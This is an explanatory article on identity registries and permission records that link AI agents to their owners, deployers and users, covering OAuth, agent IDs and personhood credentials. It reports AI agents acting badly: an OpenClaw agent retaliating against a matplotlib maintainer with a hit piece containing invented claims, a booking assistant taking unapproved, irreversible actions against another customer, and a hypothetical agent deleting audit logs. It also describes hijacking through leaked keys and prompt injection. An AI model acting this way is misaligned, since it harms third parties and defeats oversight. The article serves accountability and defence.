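# Linking AI agents to their human owners, representatives and users: identity registries and permission records

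## Owners, representatives and users: what a record must contain

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. It may order goods, send messages or change entries in a database, and the recipient usually sees only a network request. Identity registries and permission records are meant to supply information that the request leaves out. A registry is a maintained list of agents and the people or organisations linked to them. A permission record shows who allowed an agent to do what, and for how long. Companies, standards bodies and governments are working on both, largely by adapting methods they already use for employees, websites and ordinary software.

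A clinic might rent an agent from a software company and make one of the clinic's doctors responsible for the agent's clinical work. A patient asks the agent, through the clinic's app, to renew her blood-pressure prescription, and it sends a request to a pharmacy that has never dealt with the agent before. Even if local licensing rules allow this, the pharmacist still has to decide whether to trust the request.

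### Four parties and several meanings of "owner"

An agent's owner, in the most useful sense, is the person or organisation that controls its existence and can change it or shut it down. Here the owner is the software company. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent or offers it to users. The doctor is the agent's representative, the named and usually licensed person who answers for its work in a regulated role. The patient is the user, who gives the agent its task and on whose behalf it acts.

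In ordinary speech, "owner" has other meanings too. It can refer to property, where the company probably holds the copyright while the clinic has a rental contract and perhaps the computers. People also often use it for whoever pays when something goes wrong, which could be the company, the clinic, the doctor or an insurer, depending on contracts and local law. Even control can be split, since the clinic can switch off its own copy without the company's help. If a form has a single box marked "owner", different people will fill it in differently. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) adds a technical sense, using "resource owner" for whoever can grant access to protected data. The patient might be the resource owner for her own medication list, though she has no claim on the agent.

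"Principal" needs similar care because it has two meanings. It can mean any party whose authority an agent exercises. An agent renewing a prescription may have two such principals, since it uses the patient's authority to read her medication list and the doctor's authority to prescribe. Security engineers use the same word for anything a computer system recognises as a separate entity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses the second meaning when it recommends making each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys.

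A user is linked to one instance of an agent rather than to the agent as a whole. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as the model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with its own history and tools. The next patient gets another instance of the same product. The person typing is not always the patient, who may have handed her phone to her daughter. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed around one person and counted 118 distinct risks once other people became involved, 94 of them backed by the studies' own evidence. In some care settings, an assistant could attach one person's conversation history to another person, which is a dangerous mistake when a prescription is involved.

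### From identity to legal responsibility

Five ideas tend to run together in discussions of agents, and a record that settles one of them can leave the next wide open.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines a digital identity as attributes that uniquely describe a subject within a given context. The agent may have a number that is unique within the software company's system but means nothing to a pharmacy. NIST explains in its digital identity guidelines that the real person behind an account may stay unknown, which is fine for some services. Identifying that person takes a separate check of documents or other evidence. Chan and colleagues use "identity binding" for the process of authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions.

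Authentication means proving who one is by showing possession of something already tied to an account, such as a password, a phone or a cryptographic key. Someone who copies an agent's identifier into a message cannot authenticate as the agent without its key, but someone who steals the key can. When an agent acts for a person, both the agent and the person need to be authenticated. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, separates authenticating the agent's software from authenticating the human and capturing her intent to delegate. Delegation here means giving the agent limited authority while recording both parties.

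Authorisation concerns what a person or agent may do. A properly authenticated agent might request a drug that the patient has never taken, and the pharmacy should refuse. A computer system may also permit actions that a person has not allowed. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The agent also had enough access to remove another customer from a waiting list, and did so. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted the next day that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

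Attribution is working out who did something. If the patient, the agent and a receptionist all use one account, a permitted renewal could have come from any of them. South reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. Even an accurate log can mislead, as in a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. An intruder takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log correctly names the trusted agent, so the entries look legitimate and the intrusion is detected late.

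A log cannot establish who is legally responsible for the result. Even if it proves that this instance requested double the right dose, the fault might lie in the company's last update, the clinic's settings or the doctor's supervision. Chan and colleagues point out that an employee using an agent, the managers reviewing it and the employer could each bear some responsibility. They still think it is worth linking the agent to a legal person, because this gives an injured party somewhere to start. The cyber-security agencies sensibly tell organisations to define legal accountability in their own policies, but a court need not follow a clinic's policy.

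### The technical tools

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer signs with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature and detect changes to the text. According to NIST, a signature does not hide the message or stop someone from sending the same signed message again. A pharmacy that accepts signed prescription renewals therefore needs a serial number or something similar in each one, or it could fill the same renewal twice.

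A public key is only a number, so the pharmacy needs evidence that it belongs to the clinic's agent. A certificate provides this evidence. It is a statement linking an identifier to a public key, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that others trust for this purpose. The certificate is only as reliable as the authority's checks, and it covers only what the authority checked. If the authority checked only who controls a web address, for example, the certificate doesn't show that a doctor is licensed.

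An access token is a string of characters that software presents to gain access. It represents a permission's scope (the actions and resources it covers) and period of validity. Some tokens are reference numbers that a system looks up, while others contain the permission in a form that the system can verify. Access can outlast a short-lived token because the issuer may also supply a refresh token, which the software exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

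OAuth is a standard for granting such tokens. Hardt gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to use photographs that she stores on another site. Instead of giving the printing service her password, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server then issues the printing service a token. In the clinic, the patient has the woman's role, the agent has the printing service's role, and the medical record system holds the protected data. OAuth handles permission, while OpenID Connect, a protocol built on top of it, handles login. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list both among the standards they might apply to agents. A replacement for the current version of OAuth, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt,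 2026), had reached draft 17 in October.

An audit log is a dated list of events that lets someone reconstruct what happened. It is of little use if the agent can edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has write access across a company's file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete entries until a human approves it.

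### A model record for the clinic's agent

The table sets out what the pharmacist, or an investigator a year later, might need. The names, numbers and dates are fictitious.

| Field | Entry | Who can confirm it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Renewal agent, version 4.2, instance 88301 | Software company | Agent: years; version: weeks; instance: minutes |
| Owner | Software company, with its registration number | Company register, for the company's existence; contract, for its control of the agent | Years |
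| Deployer | Clinic, with its legal name and address | Clinic's regulator | Years |
| Representative | Dr Hale, licence 48213, expires 31 March 2028 | Licensing board, for the licence; clinic, for the appointment | Usually years, but can end in a day |
| User | Patient 20771, acting for herself | Clinic's login system | Minutes |
| Scope | One renewal of her current tablets; no new drug or change of dose | Clinic's permission system | Minutes |
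| Who granted it, and when | Dr Hale: standing rule for renewals, 2 November 2026. Patient: this request, 4 December 2026, 09:14 | Signature or login record of each | Permanent once written; each request adds an entry |
| Expiry | Doctor's rule: 31 January 2027. Patient's request: 4 December 2026, 09:44 | Clinic's permission system | Months for the rule; minutes for the request |
| Revocation | None as of 09:14 | Clinic's permission system, at the moment of use | Can change at any minute |
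| History of changes | Dr Hale took over on 1 September 2026; version 4.2 replaced 4.1 on 20 November 2026 | Audit log | Years; grows with every change |

Booth and colleagues asked the public which metadata an agent's identity needs and whether that metadata should be fixed or depend on the task. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The clinic needs both kinds of metadata. The owner, deployer and representative can be stored in a registry that someone edits a few times a year. The user, scope and revocation status have to come from a live system when the agent acts. A stable identifier for the agent can link the two.

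Slow fields tend to go wrong because nobody looks at them. Dr Hale may leave in June and remain the named representative until Christmas. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key missing from it. That would catch an unlisted agent, but to catch a listed agent whose doctor has left, the clinic would also have to check its staff list and the licensing board. Fast fields usually go wrong because a system checks a permission once at start-up, keeps the answer, and goes on acting after someone has withdrawn the grant. The agencies want a fresh check for each request.

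The history row shows that Dr Hale approved the standing rule on 2 November, when the clinic was running version 4.1, but nothing in the record shows whether her approval extends to 4.2. A dated authorisation history, showing who granted, used, changed and withdrew each permission, at least exposes this problem, which a list of current permissions would hide. South argues for including an agent's model, version and capabilities in its identity so that a service can adjust the agent's access according to the risk.

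Few people should see the whole record. The pharmacist needs to see the doctor's licence and the scope and current status of the permission, but not the patient's conversation with the agent. Chan and colleagues stress that linking an identity to an agent does not require publishing it. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it under set conditions, such as in a legal claim, though someone would have to decide who may request it.

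### Why a password or a key does not supply this record

The quickest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the user's password. Hardt described the drawbacks of sharing passwords with third-party software in 2012. The software has to store the password, often in readable form, and gets far broader access than it needs. The person cannot limit how long that access lasts, or cut off one program without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects. A password fills in the table's user row badly, because the agent's actions now look like the patient's own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, acknowledges that people still give agents their credentials.

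A service account belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose the clinic's renewal agent, appointment agent and billing program all log in through the same one. The pharmacy can tell that a request came from the clinic, but not which program sent it, which patient asked for it or which doctor is responsible for it. If the renewal agent misbehaves, closing the account to stop it also stops the other two.

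An API key is a secret string that one program sends to another with its requests. NIST warns that static keys "do not prove identity", because any person or program that obtains one can use it. They usually give access to the whole service, and they work only with that service. Chan and colleagues note that neither an API key nor an OAuth token can link an agent's activity at different companies, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

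A well-designed OAuth token fills several rows, including scope and expiry, but it may leave out the doctor. Hardt leaves the contents of tokens to companion specifications, and the core standard doesn't require the software to have a licensed human who answers for it. Some set-ups don't identify the software either. South describes a registration method used with the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, in which any program could sign itself up and receive credentials with no link to a real developer or organisation.

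## Agents whose owners could not be identified: matplotlib and Moltbook

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, who spent the following week trying to find out whose agent it was. Nearly every row of the clinic's model record would have been blank for this agent. Less than two weeks before the attack, security researchers had found that Moltbook, a social network for agents, was exposing its members' credentials. Moltbook recorded owners but did little to verify them, and outsiders could act under other people's entries. The agent behind the attack and many of those on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers.

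### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers require a human who understands the code to take responsibility for each contribution. An account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. In a comment quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, he noted that the account's own website described it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was meant for human contributors. About half an hour later, the agent posted a link in the same discussion to an article attacking Shambaugh by name.

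In a second post about the affair, *Two Hours of War*, crabby-rathbun (2026) linked to the refused code and to the article, whose web address includes the date 11 February. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised and continued to send code to other projects.

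Shambaugh could learn very little about who was behind the agent, crabby-rathbun. Its profile on GitHub, where the exchange took place, listed programming languages, scientific specialities and a "crustacean fact of the day", but no person's name and no contact address. A reader of Shambaugh's blog ran an image search on the profile picture and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who died in 1943. When people on GitHub argued that the operator was responsible, the agent gave its own name, answering that "MJ (crabby-rathbun)" had deployed it.

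Shambaugh learned more from the account's public activity about how the agent behaved than about who owned it. He plotted the timestamps using a method that another programmer, Robert Lehmann, had sent him, and found activity at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. The regular activity is good evidence that software was operating the account, but it can't show whether someone had told the software to retaliate.

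Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked claimants to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible test, but it shows only that a claimant controls the account, not who the claimant is.

About six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously. This person appears to have been the agent's owner, deployer and user. They described the project as a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so that, as Shambaugh notes, no single company could see everything it did. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had supervised the agent through replies of five to ten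 words. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

Much of this remains unproved. The owner posted their statement on the agent's blog, which shows some control over it, but Shambaugh calls them "anonymous and unverifiable" and has no logs beyond GitHub's. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His reasoning is careful, but the 75% estimate depends partly on the account of the owner, who had reason to play down their role.

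A dated history of the agent's instructions would have helped more here than the owner's name. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file that both the owner and the agent can edit. This agent's file included the line "Don't stand down", and the owner said they did not know when it was added. Without earlier versions of the file, nobody can tell whether the owner made the agent combative or the agent gradually became so through its own edits.

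Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then went inactive. He had found clues to the owner's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. The maintainers had already decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code to be worth having.

### What it took to claim an agent on Moltbook

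Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum on which only agents were supposed to post. Its front page, which the programmer Simon Willison captured two days later, told people to "Tweet to verify ownership". A copy of the joining instructions on Playbooks, a site that collects instructions for agents, fills in the steps:

1. The human sends the agent a link to Moltbook's instructions.
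2. The agent sends Moltbook a name and a short description of what it does.
3. Moltbook returns an API key, a claim link and a verification code.
4. The agent passes the claim link to the human.
5. The human posts a message on the social network X, and Moltbook activates the agent.

According to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), the owner's post on X read something like "I'm claiming my AI agent 'AgentName' on @moltbook". After that, the agent needed only its API key. The instructions in a later copy on ClawHub include the warning "Your API key is your identity" for agents and add an email check before the post on X.

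Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) treated the claim as verification that a person owned the agent, and allowed each X account to claim one agent. The claim showed only that somebody with an X account had announced a link to an agent. X accounts can be pseudonymous, the account holder might not have been running the agent, and the "agent" might have been a human typing.

Still, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* matched 10,659 of the 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February to an X profile with at least one post besides the claim. Anyone could have made the same match, which is useful to a person with a complaint but uncomfortable for an owner who expected some privacy. But Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 30.9% of 18,651 owner accounts had no followers. Some of those may have been throwaway accounts, though plenty of real people use X only to read.

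The entries also went out of date quickly. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, tried to contact owners for interviews, which tested the registry in a way its operators apparently had not. In data running to mid-June, 97% of 181,946 agents had an X handle on record. The researchers checked 1,494 handles and found that 213, about one in seven, belonged to accounts that had since disappeared, changed name or been suspended. For 256 agents, they found no way to reach the owner.

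### The exposed database

On 31 January the security firm Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to anyone on the web. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not limit how fast someone could register agents and had no way to check that an agent was an AI.

An average of 88 agents per owner is hard to reconcile with a rule of one agent per X account. If Moltbook enforced the rule, roughly 99% of its registered agents had no owner on record. If it did not, some people owned large numbers of agents. In either case, the figure of 1.5 million agents counted database entries, and the much smaller number of agents in the data that Lai and colleagues collected suggests that most of these entries were empty and never posted.

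For each agent, the database exposed the API key, the token for claiming ownership and the verification code. Anyone with the key could post and send messages as that agent. Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Wiz also changed an existing post, showing that outsiders could do so. Moltbook closed the last hole at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, just over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz gives no count of hijacked agents. The name on a post from before the fix is weak evidence of who wrote it.

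People who had followed the rules were also harmed, because the database held owners' email addresses, which Moltbook was supposed to keep private.

Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, cancelled every key and restarted on 3 February. Li used the shutdown to test a method for telling whether agents or people were behind the posts. OpenClaw agents typically wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which he interprets as human-influenced. After the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, irregular posters made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall.

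The method is indirect, because a person can prompt an agent on a schedule and unreliable hosting can make an unattended agent post irregularly. Li also found no relationship between posting patterns and the characteristics of owners' X accounts. So even a correct entry in the owner field would not have shown whether the owner was prompting the agent.

### Both cases against the model record

The table shows what an outsider could have found in each case.

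| Field | The matplotlib agent, mid-February 2026 | A claimed Moltbook agent, 31 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Persona and software name; model unknown and changing | Name and identifier; no proof that it was an AI |
| Owner | Missing; the agent gave its own name | X handle, showing control of an X account only |
| Deployer | Missing | Missing |
| Representative | None; no regulated work | None; no regulated work |
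| User | Missing | Missing |
| Scope | Missing; the owner described it later | Missing; the key gave full control of the account |
| Who granted it, and when | Missing | The claim on X, if the owner had not deleted it |
| Expiry | None visible | None visible |
| Revocation | None visible | No way for the owner to delete the account |
| History of changes | GitHub activity, without the owner's instructions | Posts that outsiders could rewrite |

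The security firm OX Security found no working way to delete an agent's account on Moltbook, although the site's privacy policy promised that users could delete their data. Owners who had lost interest in their agent, or lost control of it, could not remove their name from it.

### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message from Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, calling it "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". This overstates the verification, which consisted of a post on X. DigitalToday reports that new terms after the deal made users fully responsible for what their agents do, whereas the old ones had made the agents responsible for their own posts. People still needed only an X account to sign up, so the check on who owned an agent remained much the same.

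Agents were still posting on Moltbook in June, when Lai and colleagues last collected data. The most recent evidence is slight. In October, ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) described a rival forum that presented itself as an improvement on "Moltbook (Meta)".

### What a registry would have changed

Shambaugh wanted to reach the owner and learn how they had configured the agent, and he was willing to communicate anonymously. A registry that forwarded messages without revealing names would have been enough for that, and he might have received the personality file within a day. Whether the registry would have stopped the agent sooner is much less clear, because the owner already knew about the reaction and did nothing for days. A platform willing to suspend the account matters more for stopping an agent than a contact address does.

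Knowing the owner's legal name would have helped Shambaugh seek redress. When Ars Technica covered the affair, it published quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It retracted the article and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh observes that readers knew whom to be unhappy with. He had no such person to turn to over the agent's original attack, and about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. A name would not have guaranteed him a remedy, since a court might still have had to decide how far an owner is responsible for a text they say they never read. Shambaugh had the time and technical skill to investigate and to publish his own account the same day, but someone without them would have more to gain from a registry.

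There is little evidence on whether recording owners deters abuse. An owner who was careless rather than malicious might plausibly have read the blog post before it went out if their name had been on file. On Moltbook, though, recording owners did not prevent large-scale abuse. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, and that activity of this kind fell to 0.5% only after the platform intervened.

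A hostile owner would not register. OpenClaw doesn't require registration, and no company can switch off copies of it running on private computers. AI Frontiers, a newsletter that argues for agent identifiers, accepts that malicious deployers could avoid being traced. GitHub could refuse unregistered agents, but it would first have to recognise them as agents. Shambaugh knew the agent was an AI because its website said so, and that disclosure was one of his stated reasons for rejecting its code. A rule that mainly affects agents that identify themselves gives their owners a reason to pass them off as people.

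Platforms already held some of the missing information. GitHub requires an email address to open an account, Moltbook had email addresses and X handles, and any company that charged for its models probably had billing details. Investigators can sometimes work from such records. AI Frontiers notes that people eventually traced the agents behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face back to OpenAI. A registry would mainly help private individuals, who cannot easily get these records. It would help most when an owner had spread an agent across several providers, as this one had.

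The registry could also send victims to the wrong person. If someone had used a stolen Moltbook key to publish an attack like the one on Shambaugh, the registry would have led the victim to the agent's registered owner, and the later terms would have made that owner fully responsible for a stranger's post.

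## Identifiers for running agents and links to a legal person

On Moltbook, an owner's name belonged to an account, and anyone with the account's key could act under that name. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed attaching this kind of information to the running agent instead. The proposal built on brief suggestions in two earlier papers and on a comparison with aircraft. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident records, while the model name leads only to facts about the type. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds ways of linking the agent to a person or company.

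### What an ID contains

An ID in this scheme consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any facts that might help someone deal with the agent. The attributes can describe past incidents, test results, the agent's current instructions, or its relationship to other agents. The ID can contain the attributes or link to them.

Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes for a deployer that wants to try the idea: a system card, in which a developer describes a system's abilities, limits and tests; a database of incidents; and the IDs of any agents that the instance came from or created. These don't include the user's name, so a basic ID contains much less information about people than the clinic's model record does. They think a user identifier may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent controls critical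 infrastructure.

### Why each instance needs its own ID

The 2024 paper treats an instance as roughly one chat session. Two patients at the clinic may use the same version of the renewal agent, but one patient's instance might have read a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker (prompt injection). A warning attached to that instance would let the pharmacist refuse it and serve the rest, whereas a warning attached to the whole product would cast suspicion on thousands of unaffected instances.

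The proposed format is a system identifier, a colon and an instance identifier. The clinic's agent might be "renewal-4.2:88301". Every instance of version 4.2 shares the part before the colon, and the number after it belongs to only one instance. The system identifier should change if the underlying model changes. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh switched between several companies' models, so it would have needed a new system identifier each time.

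Software is easier to copy than an aircraft, and the scheme needs rules for what happens to an ID when somebody does so.

| Event | What happens to the ID | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user reopens a saved session | It stays the same, or a new ID links to the old one | Earlier incidents may still explain the agent's behaviour |
| A user asks for a second version of a reply and continues from both (branching) | Each branch gets its own ID, linked to the common ancestor | The branches now act independently |
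| A user trains the model further on new data (fine-tuning) | The system identifier changes and links to the original | Training can change behaviour |
| A user combines several instances into one | The combination gets a new ID, linked to its parts | The parts can go on running separately |

These rules work only when the deployer can see the event. A user who pastes an old conversation into a new session creates a branch without any link. Someone could also rent two instances and combine them in a private program without the companies that supply them knowing. Chan and colleagues say a deployer could look for copying by comparing a user's sessions, but consider this invasive and perhaps justified only in high-stakes work.

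The links can also reveal too much about earlier users. If one person starts from a copy of another person's session, the new ID may link back to records of incidents in the original. These records are useful to anyone dealing with the copy, but they disclose information about the first user, who is no longer involved.

### Checking that an ID is genuine

Suppose the software company writes an ID for instance 88301, and the pharmacy receives it with a renewal request. Chan and colleagues give four conditions for trusting it: the ID has arrived unchanged, the company really wrote it, it belongs to the instance making the request, and the pharmacy trusts the company.

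An attacker could tamper with the ID on its way to the pharmacy, for instance by deleting a past incident, but the encryption that protects ordinary web connections already guards against this. An attacker could also spoof an ID by writing a new one and claiming that the company issued it. The company can defeat spoofing by signing its IDs, as long as the pharmacy has a reliable copy of the company's public key.

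Instance spoofing, in which an attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to another agent, is harder to stop. The company's signature is still valid because the company did write the ID. The defence is to bind the ID to the particular output it accompanies. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to images and other content, as a possible model. An attacker who steals the signing key would get past this defence too.

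No signature can make the company trustworthy, and the 2024 paper deliberately leaves that condition aside.

### A genuine ID can still be wrong

An ID can pass every one of these checks and still contain false information. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 after March 2023 but, according to Chan and colleagues, had still not updated the original system card as of April 2024. A correctly signed ID linking to that card would have described an older model. If the clinic kept signing records that named Dr Hale after she had left, the signatures would prove only that the clinic had made the statements and that nobody had altered them.

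Regular audits could catch such errors if the auditors do their job. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. They cite Edelman's finding that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This was probably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal. Visitors could not have detected the problem by verifying a seal, because the seals were genuine.

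Some attributes can become false within minutes. In one of the 2024 scenarios, a trusted third party reads an agent's history, confirms that it contains no prompt injection and adds a certificate to the agent's ID. The certificate could become false if the agent then opens a malicious web page. To keep it current, the third party would have to keep reading the agent's whole history, which in the clinic would include the patient's medical conversation.

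The model behind the agent can change too. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, criticise an earlier scheme that stores a hash of the model (a short code computed from its files) in the agent's identity document. An outside issuer vouches for the hash, but an attacker who compromises the issuer can have it vouch for a different model, and nothing checks which model is running. Their alternative compares the agent's behaviour with a recorded profile. They prove that this detects tampering under stated assumptions. However, agents that nobody has tampered with also change their behaviour after updates or on unfamiliar tasks, so a practical version would need to avoid flagging every such change.

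### Tracing a scam caller

Links between parent and child IDs matter most when one agent creates others. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which a person tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several companies, and gives each one victims to call. Each sub-agent's ID names its deployer and links to the agent that created it.

The telephone company asks for an ID before connecting each sub-agent and stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the company passes the records to the police, who take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if they need one. The police follow the links back to the original agent and identify the user from its deployer's logs, so they can treat twenty seemingly unrelated callers as one case against that person.

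The paper claims only a modest benefit from IDs. The police could already ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses, so IDs might only save time. A scammer could also choose deployers that don't issue IDs, or run the sub-agents privately. The telephone company could refuse to connect agents without IDs, but like GitHub in Shambaugh's case, it would first have to recognise the caller as an agent.

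The chain also depends on cooperation between companies. If one company creates a sub-agent at another, the second company must accept the parent's ID and record it. Companies must also cooperate when one builds a product on another's system. Chan and colleagues suggest that the company selling the finished product pass along the supplier's ID. Their scam case is still hypothetical, and no effect on crime has been measured.

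### Linking the agent to a person

The police in this scenario find only a user account, which may be registered to "John Smith" with a disposable email address. Identity binding is meant to solve this problem by authenticating a person or organisation and then linking that identity to the agent. Moltbook linked agents to identities but did hardly any authentication.

Banks already authenticate their customers thoroughly, but many other services know their users only by a pseudonym. According to the 2025 paper, there is no comparable system for anyone other than the user who takes on responsibility for an agent, such as an insurer. A deployer can add an identity to an agent's output as metadata or as a hidden watermark, but people can strip the metadata and may be able to remove the watermark.

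Chan and colleagues leave open how much of the identity others should see. One option is to make it public, which suits the clinic and Dr Hale because a pharmacist has good reason to look up a doctor's licence. It would be a poor choice for the patient, and dangerous for a whistleblower who uses an agent to contact a journalist.

Alternatively, an intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it on legal demand, as internet providers do when criminal investigators ask who was using an IP address. Shambaugh could then have gone to court to learn who owned the agent that attacked him.

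The most private option is to prove only that some real person is responsible for the agent. Nobody who deals with the agent learns that person's name, and there may be no way to find it out later.

### Personhood credentials and selective disclosure

Proving that an unnamed person exists requires selective disclosure, which means revealing only part of a credential. Dr Hale could show that her licence is valid without showing her date of birth. A zero-knowledge proof goes further and uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, it could show that a buyer is over 18 without giving the buyer's age.

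*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the statement "I am a person". It sets two requirements. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The person can use it under a different pseudonym at each service, and no one can connect the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services share all their data. For example, a state could give a credential to every holder of a tax number without being able to see where people used it.

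The holder's phone commonly creates the pseudonyms by combining a secret number with the name of the service, using a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A person always gets the same pseudonym at one service, so the service can spot a second registration, but gets a different pseudonym at another service. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing which one.

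Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers. A single issuer would have too much power over who can take part in online life, while unlimited credentials would let one person pose as many people. With a few issuers, a person could hold only a few credentials.

With a personhood credential, an agent could show that it acts for a real person, and a service could hold that person to a limit. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. A limit per person would have made this much harder, though it would not have revealed his name. A personhood credential also can't show whether its holder is impersonating somebody else.

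### A working example: World's AgentKit

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity company that scans people's irises to check that each person enrols only once. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company launched AgentKit, which lets an enrolled person delegate proof of their uniqueness to an agent. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, World calls the result a "human-backed agent", which can prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who.

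Browserbase, a company that supplies web browsers for agents to use, explains the process in Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*:

1. The person has a one-time scan at a device called an Orb and receives a World ID.
2. The person registers a wallet address, an account controlled by a private key, in AgentBook, a register on World's own blockchain.
3. Before each browser session, the agent uses the wallet's key to sign a message containing the web address it is contacting and a short expiry time.
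4. Browserbase checks the message and its expiry, works out from the signature which wallet signed it, and looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

Browserbase gives agents that pass a browser that several bot-blocking companies recognise. Those that fail get a standard browser, and Browserbase never turns away a paid request for lack of proof. Similarly, Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in.

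The expiry time and web address make it hard to reuse a copied message elsewhere. But the proof identifies a wallet, so ten instances sharing one wallet look identical. It also doesn't record what the person asked for. The clinic's pharmacist would learn that a human was involved somewhere, but would still need the doctor's licence and the scope of the permission. Signed delegation is meant to supply that scope.

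Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that World has since opened the toolkit to individuals, who can delegate tasks to an agent that carries this proof. In principle, a service could then limit an offer to one per person, however many agents that person ran, if AgentBook linked all the agents' wallets to the same World ID.

AgentKit hides a person's name better than it hides their activity. If an agent uses the same wallet at several services, those services can link its visits by comparing wallet addresses. Browserbase points out that one wallet can handle both payment and proof of personhood, which is convenient but adds a public record of payments on a blockchain. If the owner bought the currency from an exchange that checked identity documents, the exchange could reveal the owner's name. When an agent reuses one wallet in this way, AgentKit does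 not provide the unlinkability that Adler and colleagues require.

### Testing the privacy objections

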